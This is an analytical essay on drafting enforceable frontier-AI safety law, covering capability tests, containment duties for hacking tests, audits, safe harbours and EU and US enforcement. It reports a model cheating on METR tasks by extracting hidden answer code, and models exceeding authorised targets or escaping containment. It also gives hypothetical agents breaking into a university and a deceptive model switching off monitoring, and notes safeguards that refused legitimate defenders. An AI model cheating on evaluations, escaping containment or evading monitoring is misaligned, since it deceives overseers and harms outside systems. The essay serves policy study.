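Lawmakers could instead regulate what a model can do. For example, a statute could require extra safeguards for any model with a "50% time horizon" above 30 hours. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of 30 hours can complete half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person 30 hours.

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The overall measurement depended on how METR treated cheating attempts.

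| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR can measure reliably |

The extra safeguards would not apply under METR's normal method, which counts cheating as failure, but they would if cheating counted as success or the attempts were discarded. All three methods are defensible. A model that cheats has not done the task, but a law about dangerous abilities might well treat breaking into the answer key as one of them. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks, although it seems neutral.

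METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and says that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Even if legislators chose METR's usual method, they would have to specify whether the test uses the estimate or the confidence interval, since the interval around 11.3 hours includes 30 hours.

METR still assessed the risk, using other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable way for experts to work, but it relies on the kind of judgement that a numerical limit is meant to keep out of court.

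Scores can vary almost as much when nobody suspects cheating. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that test how well a model explores and plans. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a newer OpenAI model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

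The score also depends on how much reasoning the model does. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at a low one and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. For the same model and test, a developer could therefore report 17.5% to stay below a legal limit or 99.9% to impress customers.

ARC Prize publishes results from both harnesses because the standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other better shows what a model can do with its own company's tools. A safety law should probably use the higher score, since an attacker would choose the best tools available. But someone may later find a harness that raises the score further. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released, gained from a different harness.

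Differences between test harnesses are easy to miss. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web had made the same mistake. A judge with no technical training would be unlikely to notice it unless one side's expert pointed it out.

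The test may also be wrong. Audits have found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A statute that named either would have needed a quick way to adopt a corrected version.

To make a capability limit testable, a legislature or regulator would have to fix at least:

- the version of the model, and which of its safeguards are on;
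- the harness, the tools and the amount of reasoning;
- the version of the test and the number of attempts;
- the treatment of cheating;
- whether the estimate or one end of its confidence interval must stay below the limit.

It could do all this for one test, as METR and ARC Prize do. But these details belong in regulations that an agency can change quickly, not in a statute.

Proving that a model is safe is harder still, because no finite number of trials can rule out a rare failure. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a developer that ran such a test 300 times without a failure could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate was below about 1%.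 At a rate of 1%, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 failures. The result would also be weak evidence about tasks that do not resemble the test.

### How companies can pass a test and miss its purpose

A capability limit is a performance standard, a rule that requires a result and lets each company decide how to achieve it. Economists and regulators often recommend such rules because companies can look for the cheapest way to achieve the result. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied what happens when companies instead look for the cheapest way to pass the test.

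His main example is diesel engines. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes how manufacturers in the 1990s programmed truck engines to run cleanly at the speeds the EPA tested, then switch on the open road to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. The trucks released over a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers paid $83 million. Volkswagen later did much the same with its cars for nearly seven years, and their emissions on the road reached more than 40 times the legal limit.

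The EPA's emissions limits were precise and its laboratory tests gave consistent results, but both failed because the engines behaved differently outside the laboratory. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody has programmed them to do so.

*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes other problems that can arise without fraud, including "teaching to the test", in which companies satisfy the words of a rule at the expense of its purpose. If a law required models to refuse 1,000 published requests for help with weapons, developers could train them on those requests. The models might then pass the test but still answer the same questions when they are reworded.

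Coglianese also warns of tunnel vision, in which regulators pursue one goal and forget others. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them either, so they left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Something similar happened after the Hugging Face hack, when the company's staff tried to investigate with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they had to use an open model instead. A law that tested only how often models refuse to help with hacking could lead to more defenders being blocked, because defenders and attackers often ask similar questions.

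A measurable standard does not always prevent litigation either. Coglianese points out that businesses and environmental groups have both sued the EPA over its emissions limits. He accepts that any kind of regulation can suffer from these problems and that performance standards may still be the best choice in some settings. But he argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) that they work only "when regulated firms’ performance can be assured".

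An AI regulator could meet that condition more often by keeping some test questions secret and replacing them regularly. It could publish its method, scoring rules and sample questions to answer companies' objection that they cannot prepare for a test they have not seen. It could also compare test results with logs from ordinary use, much like measuring a car's emissions on the road. If a model never went beyond its instructions in tests but did so every week in the company's offices, the regulator would need to replace the test.

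A legislature can largely avoid performance standards for containing AI agents by specifying the steps developers must take. A court can then check compliance without deciding how capable or safe the model is.

### Rewriting "adequate safeguards"

An AI safety law might include the clause "A developer must maintain adequate safeguards during internal testing." This does not specify what the safeguards are for, who at the developer must maintain them or how anyone would know whether they were adequate. The table breaks the clause into duties that a court could check, for one important kind of internal test.

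| Part | Redrafted duty |
|---|---|
| Actor | A large frontier developer must appoint a containment officer for each test. |
| Trigger | The duties apply to any internal test of a frontier model's ability to break into computer systems in which the model can run code. |
| Procedure before the test | The officer must sign a list of permitted outside addresses. In the 24 hours before the test, an engineer who did not build the test network must run the state's published set of connection attempts. The test may not start if any attempt reaches an address that is not on the list. |
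| Procedure during the test | A person with the power to stop the test must be on duty, and must stop it within 15 minutes if a test machine connects to an address that is not on the list. |
| Record | The developer must log every connection, alert and response on a system that the test machines cannot write to, and keep the logs for five years. |
| Deadline | The developer must report any connection to an unlisted address to the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours of the connection. |
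| Updating | The Department of Technology must review its set of connection attempts every year, and within 60 days of learning that an agent has found another way out. Changes take effect 90 days after publication. |

The numbers are only examples. Fifteen minutes may be far too long for an agent that works much faster than a person, and a legislature would want evidence of how quickly developers can stop a test. It would also have to decide whether the developer's own engineer may run the check or an outside body must.

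Both time limits start when the connection is made, even if the company hasn't noticed it. A company therefore can't gain time by ignoring its alerts or by debating whether an event qualifies as an "incident". This is strict, because a company could miss the deadline without knowing that anything had happened, but it also gives the company a strong reason to read its logs.

The redraft avoids "cyberattack", a term several state laws use. Connecticut defines it as unauthorised access that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. That definition sensibly excludes security tests approved by the system's owner, but it might also exclude an agent that broke in and only read confidential files. A list of permitted addresses works regardless of what the agent does after it gets out.

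The updating mechanism would let California's Department of Technology change the requirements, whereas SB 53 only has it recommend changes. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself. SB 53 does offer a small precedent by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent. The office must withdraw that acceptance if the standard no longer qualifies.

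### An agent reaches a university's computers

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into a set of practice servers. A technician has mistakenly left a route to the internet open, and nobody ran the connection check beforehand. The model finds the route, enters a university's computers with a stolen password and copies research files. It continues for two hours because the person on duty is asleep. The company doesn't report the incident, and SB 53 probably doesn't require it to, because no one was physically harmed.

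Under the redrafted duties, the state could prove three violations from the logs: the missing check, the two-hour delay and the missing report. It might need one engineer to explain the records. The duties might also have prevented the breach, because the check would probably have found the open route.

The original clause would probably cover this case too, since few judges would consider a sleeping supervisor an adequate safeguard. But the state would have to prove what adequate safeguards were, and the company could call experts to testify that its other precautions were good by industry standards. The state could still win, but it would spend much more on the case.

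In a variation of this case, the developer still follows every step, but its list of permitted addresses includes a server from which the agent can download free software. An engineer has warned by email that this server is badly secured. The agent takes control of the server and uses it to reach the university.

The redrafted duties do not cover this breach because the test machines connected only to a permitted address, so no time limit started and the developer has nothing to report. Under the original clause, the state could use the engineer's email as evidence that the company knew of the danger and could have avoided it. The company might reply that the agent needed the software and that no one had seen such an attack before, so the outcome would be uncertain.

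| What happens | Redrafted duties | "Adequate safeguards" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an open route while the supervisor sleeps | Clear violations | Probably a violation, but expensive to prove |
| The agent escapes through a permitted server | No violation | Possibly a violation, because of the email |
| The developer skips the check, but no agent escapes | Clear violation | Hard to prove |
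| A test machine contacts an unlisted server to set its clock | Violation unless someone stops the test and reports it | No violation |
| An agent escapes during training, not a test | Not covered | Probably not covered |

In the third case, the redrafted duties let the state act before anything goes wrong, without having to show how likely an escape was. The fourth case shows the drawback of such simple duties, because the developer would have to stop a useful test over a harmless connection. Most developers would avoid this problem by adding the clock server to their list, though a long list gives agents more ways to escape.

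The last case resembles OpenAI's escape in September, which happened during a training run. A legislature could add training to the trigger, but the next escape might happen while engineers are using an agent to write ordinary code.

### Adding a general duty for what the tests omit

A legislature can keep the redrafted duties and add a broader one, such as:

> A large frontier developer must take reasonable care to prevent its frontier models from entering other people's computer systems without permission, whether during training, testing or internal use. Complying with the specific duties is evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence.

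This is still a standard, but it is narrower than "adequate safeguards" because it specifies the event that the developer must try to prevent. It covers both the permitted server and the escape during training. A court would have to decide only whether a sensible developer would have done more to keep the model out of other people's systems, not what the safeguards were for or whether the model posed a material risk of catastrophe.

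The specific duties would make the general one cheaper to enforce. For the permitted server, the state would already have a list with the officer's signature, a complete log of connections and the name of the person on duty. Without these records, it might spend a year trying to find out what had happened. A breach of a specific duty could also help prove a breach of the general one, if the missing precaution would have stopped the escape.

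Courts often look to common practice to decide what is reasonable. Curl, discussing a California chatbot law, warns that companies then have little reason to do more than their competitors. A court can find a whole industry's practice unreasonable, as a federal appeals court did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when it held a tugboat owner liable for failing to carry working radios even though few tugs had them. But judges rarely do this, and may be reluctant to when the technology is new. The specific duties would help because a legislature can set them above common practice from the start.

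A legislature could make the general duty more predictable for companies by allowing penalties under it only after a model has entered an outside system. Such an escape leaves evidence, and the judge would assess what the company did about a danger that had proved real. The state could still penalise careless testing earlier under the specific duties, and could seek an injunction if it had strong evidence that an escape was coming. This limit would be much less suitable for a duty to prevent biological attacks, because the first failure could kill thousands of people.

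The statute should also count each test without a check as a separate violation. A developer that skipped 50 checks would then face 50 penalties, and nobody would have to argue about what counts as one violation, as they might under SB 53.

Court rulings under the general duty would also show the state which rules to write next. If a court found that the developer should not have relied on a badly secured download server, the Department of Technology could add to its published tests an attempt to break through each permitted address. On Kaplow's reasoning, the new rule would be worth writing once several developers faced the same problem.

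## Can regulators or auditors take the hard questions out of court?

Even a law with carefully written tests will probably keep a general duty, such as reasonable care, for dangers that nobody foresaw. A regulator or auditor can settle part of a dispute over what that duty requires before it goes to trial, and can sometimes make a trial unnecessary.

| Device | What it can settle | What a court may still have to decide |
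|---|---|---|
| Agency rules | What a vague term means | Whether the agency had the power to write the rule, and whether the company broke it |
| Independent audits | What the company did | Whether the auditor was right, and whether the company broke the law |
| Safe harbours | Whether a company that met stated conditions is liable | Whether it met them |
| Penalties from an agency | Whether the company broke the law, and what it must pay | Whether the agency's decision was sound or, in some American cases, everything again |

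### Rules that define a vague term

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 give the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the department may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. The law firm Davis Polk says the office will also enforce some provisions itself.

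California's agencies have no comparable power under SB 53, so none of them can decide what a "material" risk is.

Suppose the New York office adopted a rule that a model's deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" whenever it keeps the developer's monitoring switched off for more than ten minutes. The law would be clearer, because a judge would no longer have to decide how much the risk had increased. But the state would still have to prove the deception and show from the logs how long the monitoring was off, and those records would be no cheaper to obtain.

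A developer could argue that the rule misinterprets the act, and how much weight a judge gives the agency's view depends on which law governs the case. For 40 years, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. But Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable" that leaves the agency some choice. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. A federal AI law could therefore authorise an agency to define "adequate safeguards".

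*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they interpret state law. New York's highest court said in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980) that judges should defer to an agency on questions that need technical knowledge, but not on the plain reading of a statute. The office's rule would have a good chance of being upheld, because how much a model's deception adds to the risk of a catastrophe is a technical question. A rule that banned the release of certain models would be much easier to challenge. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the same court struck down a state council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the council had weighed public health against business interests without guidance from the legislature.

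In *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), California's Supreme Court distinguished an agency's rules from its opinions about what a statute means. If the legislature has authorised an agency to make rules, judges must follow any rule that is within the agency's powers and reasonably necessary. They can decide how much weight to give an agency's opinion. A judge could therefore reject the attorney general's own definition of "material risk" under SB 53 if he published one. It would still be useful, because a developer that had followed it would have a strong argument against a penalty.

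### What Illinois's auditors will check

Even with a clear rule, the state has to find out what the company did. SB 53 gives it no systematic way to check, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

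From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and its internal controls, as Levi and colleagues explain. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, so the first auditors will be checking practices that Illinois has only just begun to require.

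The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed in May before the bill passed, proposed letting an auditor see all the material she reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. The company could make her read it on its premises and forbid her to copy it. The attorney general would receive a redacted report and would presumably need a subpoena for the rest.

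The audits will do more to reduce the cost of proof than to settle what the law means or how dangerous a model is. The auditor checks whether the developer met its legal duties, which include following its own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework could get a good report. "Substantially" is also vague. If a framework promises 20 tests before each release and the developer runs 19, one auditor might find substantial compliance and another might not.

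An auditor's finding would not decide a lawsuit either, because the audit clause in the May amendment gave it no special effect in court. A company that ran 19 of its 20 tests might substantially comply and still face a penalty for the missing one. The audit report would probably help the attorney general most by showing which records to ask for. If he offered it as proof, the company could object that it is an out-of-court statement, and he might have to call the auditor as a witness. If the auditor relied on a new scientific method, Illinois's rules of evidence would also require that the method be generally accepted in its field.

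### What a California audit is worth in court

California passed two auditing laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. The state will supervise auditors, but it does not require AI developers to hire them.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit must be registered with the agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not review their own work, and must disclose what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. The state does not certify any developer or model under either law.

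An early version of SB 813 would have given developers with a certificate a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives them much weaker protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit conducted to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This clause makes the existence of an audit relevant, whether or not the developer passed. A company that ignored its auditor's warnings could still mention the audit, though the claimant would then want the judge to see the warnings. The clause applies only when someone alleges that a system has caused harm. If the attorney general sued over a missing SB 53 report, or sought an injunction before anyone was hurt, the ordinary rules of evidence would apply. Those rules would often let a judge consider a relevant audit anyway,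 so the clause probably changes little beyond ruling out the argument that an audit settles the case. Under SB 813, failing to meet a recognised standard also does not by itself make a company liable.

### How detailed should a safety framework be?

An auditor comparing a company's conduct with its safety framework can check only what the framework specifies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

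They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments may entrench useless policies by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. In their view, SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to verify the companies' claims. But the act gives the state no new power to inspect a developer's records, so public verification is more an aim than a description of what the act does.

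Frameworks must be fairly detailed if their purpose is to produce evidence. A promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. She could check a promise to run a named test before each release, have a named official review the result, and delay the release if the score passed a stated limit. However, a company with a very detailed framework may have to either revise it repeatedly or keep using an obsolete test.

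Detail is probably most useful for procedures, such as who reviews test results, who can stop a release and which records the company keeps. Procedures change more slowly than tests, and test scores are often unreliable. A company could list its current tests in an appendix and update the list whenever its methods improve.

An auditor might not have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because she would have faced the same unclear wording as a judge. But if she had raised the problem at an earlier annual audit, OpenAI could have clarified its framework before the release. A legislature could encourage this by requiring auditors to list every promise that is too vague to check.

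New York's new office may be able to require more detail by rule, because the RAISE Act already requires a framework to describe the company's approach "in detail". The three states' requirements are so similar that a developer would probably write one framework for all of them. New York's rules could therefore make frameworks more detailed in California too.

### A developer with a certificate is sued

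A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company has met stated conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business there can defend itself against some lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

Suppose a legislature created something similar for AI. In March, an independent verifier certifies that a developer's test network meets a published standard. In June, an agent escapes from the network and destroys a hospital's records. The hospital sues for $30 million, claiming that the developer was careless. The judge hears all the evidence and estimates how likely it is that the developer was careless. The table shows who wins, depending on that estimate and the certificate's legal effect.

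| Legal effect of the certificate | 50% likely | 60% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is evidence of care, but not conclusive | Developer | Hospital | Hospital |
| The judge presumes care unless the hospital shows that carelessness is more likely than not | Developer | Hospital | Hospital |
| The judge presumes care unless the hospital disproves it by clear and convincing evidence | Developer | Developer | Hospital |
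| The developer has a complete defence | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| The developer has no certificate, and by law must therefore prove that it took care | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

The first two rows have the same results because the hospital has to prove carelessness anyway. A presumption of reasonable care adds little protection unless the legislature also requires stronger evidence to overcome it. The presumption in Colorado's repealed AI Act, which the attorney general could rebut, had this weakness.

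A complete defence would mean the judge didn't have to decide what reasonable care required, but the hospital could still dispute whether the developer qualified for the defence. For example, it could question whether the developer had told the verifier about every internet connection, or whether the certificate still applied after engineers changed the network in May. These questions are narrower than whether the developer was careless, and records could answer most of them.

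Certificates could protect careless companies. If this developer thought it had a 30% chance of losing the $30 million case, a certificate that gave it a complete defence would be worth $9 million, even if the audit did not improve safety. Developers would therefore look for the most lenient verifier. The option in the last row avoids part of this problem. A company without a certificate would have to prove that it took care, much as British employers do. A hospital suing a company with a certificate would bear the ordinary burden of proof, and could still win with good evidence.

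Illinois plans a different kind of safe harbour. Under the May amendment, a developer could follow a federal standard that the state had designated as equivalent to its own law, and would be treated as complying with state law to the extent that it met that standard. But a developer that chose this option and failed to meet the standard would violate Illinois law. The law firm Akerman points out that Illinois might end up enforcing federal requirements that the federal government had chosen not to enforce.

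### The case against relying on auditors

An auditor who depends on a company's business has a reason to be lenient. The signed SB 813 and the Illinois amendment both forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. The threat of lawsuits may not do much to keep auditors careful either. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an accounting firm generally owes no duty of care to investors who rely on its audit of another company. People injured by an AI system might face the same obstacle if they sued its auditor, although *Bily* concerned financial losses, not injuries.

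Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution in an experiment with 473 factories ("Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors", 2013). They assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and their factories polluted less.

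Illinois could borrow this idea. Levi and colleagues note that the state is already allowed to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. Legislators could expand the fees to pay for audits and have the state choose the auditors. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can measure smoke from a chimney much more easily than an auditor can assess a framework.

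There may also be too few competent auditors. Akerman reports that AI safety auditing has no widely recognised certification and that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the Illinois bill partly for this reason. The association wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut are doing. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that an auditing industry was developing and included large international accounting firms.

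The later jobs of people who worked on the Carnegie report show how small the field is. One writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. If experts move this freely between companies and the bodies that check them, strict independence rules will exclude many of the best candidates. Legislators seem to have recognized this problem. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the signed law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

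High fees could reduce the number of auditors further. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the law to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The signed law lets the agency recover reasonable costs through registration fees. If only 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 to cover $5 million in costs.

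The shortage matters less for simple audits. An accounting firm can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing how to build a biological weapon. Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies, so the state needs only about a dozen audits a year. Few firms could judge whether the tests were good, but Illinois's auditors don't have to judge that unless the company promised it in its framework.

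TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that Illinois would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has merit because legislators have partly moved the problem from judges to auditors. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Auditors do have some advantages over judges, since they can spend weeks inside the company, ask engineers to explain the records, and report within a year instead of five. But an auditor's interpretation does not bind the next auditor, and the public may see only a redacted version of the reasoning.

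### How the European Commission can decide a case itself

In the European Union, a regulator can investigate a developer and fine it without going to court first. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, including those in Article 55.

The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

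The Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer without proving that the provider's model was dangerous. In 2017, it used a similar power under EU merger law to fine Facebook €110 million for misleading it about whether the company could match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. The Commission did not have to show that the misleading answers had affected its decision to approve the merger. A developer that answered a request with old blog posts, as California accuses OpenAI of doing, would take a much larger financial risk in Europe.

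The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. For a company with turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

The Commission can also use a detailed, voluntary Code of Practice to help it apply vague terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published in July 2025 and contains commitments on risk assessment, security and incident reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A provider can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55, at least until the EU publishes formal technical standards. A provider that follows neither the code nor those standards has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

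Following the code gives a provider partial protection, because only the formal standards will create a legal presumption that it has complied. Under the code, each company also writes its own safety framework and decides which risks are acceptable. The Commission may therefore have to interpret unclear promises, as an American judge would. But it can ask a company what a promise means before a model causes harm, and can fine the company for a misleading answer.

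A company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, where judges may cancel, reduce or increase it. They are more reluctant to replace the Commission's assessment of a complex question with their own. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusion. In an AI case, they would probably ask whether the Commission had good grounds for calling a risk serious, rather than estimate the risk themselves.

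Under this arrangement, the Commission both investigates and decides the case. It has to share its preliminary findings and let the company respond before imposing a fine, but the Commission also considers the response. A company might reasonably fear that officials who have spent two years building a case will not easily admit they were wrong.

### Why an American agency may need a jury

The US Constitution makes it harder for a federal agency to impose penalties in this way. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through in-house hearings. The Court gave most weight to the remedy, because civil penalties punish people and traditionally only common-law courts could do that. It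 also noted that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud those courts had always handled.

In June 2026, the Court explained how an agency can still issue penalties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the FCC's procedure, eight to one, because the orders were not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then sue and prove the whole case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings. No interest builds up in the meantime, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid penalty against the company.

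Congress could give an AI regulator the same power. The regulator's experts would examine the logs, interview engineers and explain why they thought a developer's safeguards were inadequate. If the developer paid, a court would have to decide what "adequate" meant only if the developer appealed. If it refused to pay, a jury would decide everything from the beginning, and the regulator's work would help only as preparation for the trial. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay. Some will pay anyway to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, particularly if they have to deal with the same regulator for years.

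Whether a penalty requires a jury may also depend on the type of duty. Lying about a model's safety resembles common-law fraud, so a penalty for it would almost certainly require a jury. There is no obvious common-law equivalent for failing to run a required network check. The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies decide cases about such newly created duties, but in *Jarkesy* it warned against stretching that exception.

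States have more freedom because the Seventh Amendment binds only the federal government. A state could let its agency fine an AI developer directly if the state's own constitution allowed it. In California, judges already decide penalties under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury.

Congress also has more freedom when an agency seeks an order instead of a penalty. Orders to do something or stop doing it traditionally came from courts of equity, which had no juries. So a federal AI regulator probably wouldn't need a jury trial to order a developer to disconnect its agents from the internet during hacking tests. The developer could ask a court to review the order.
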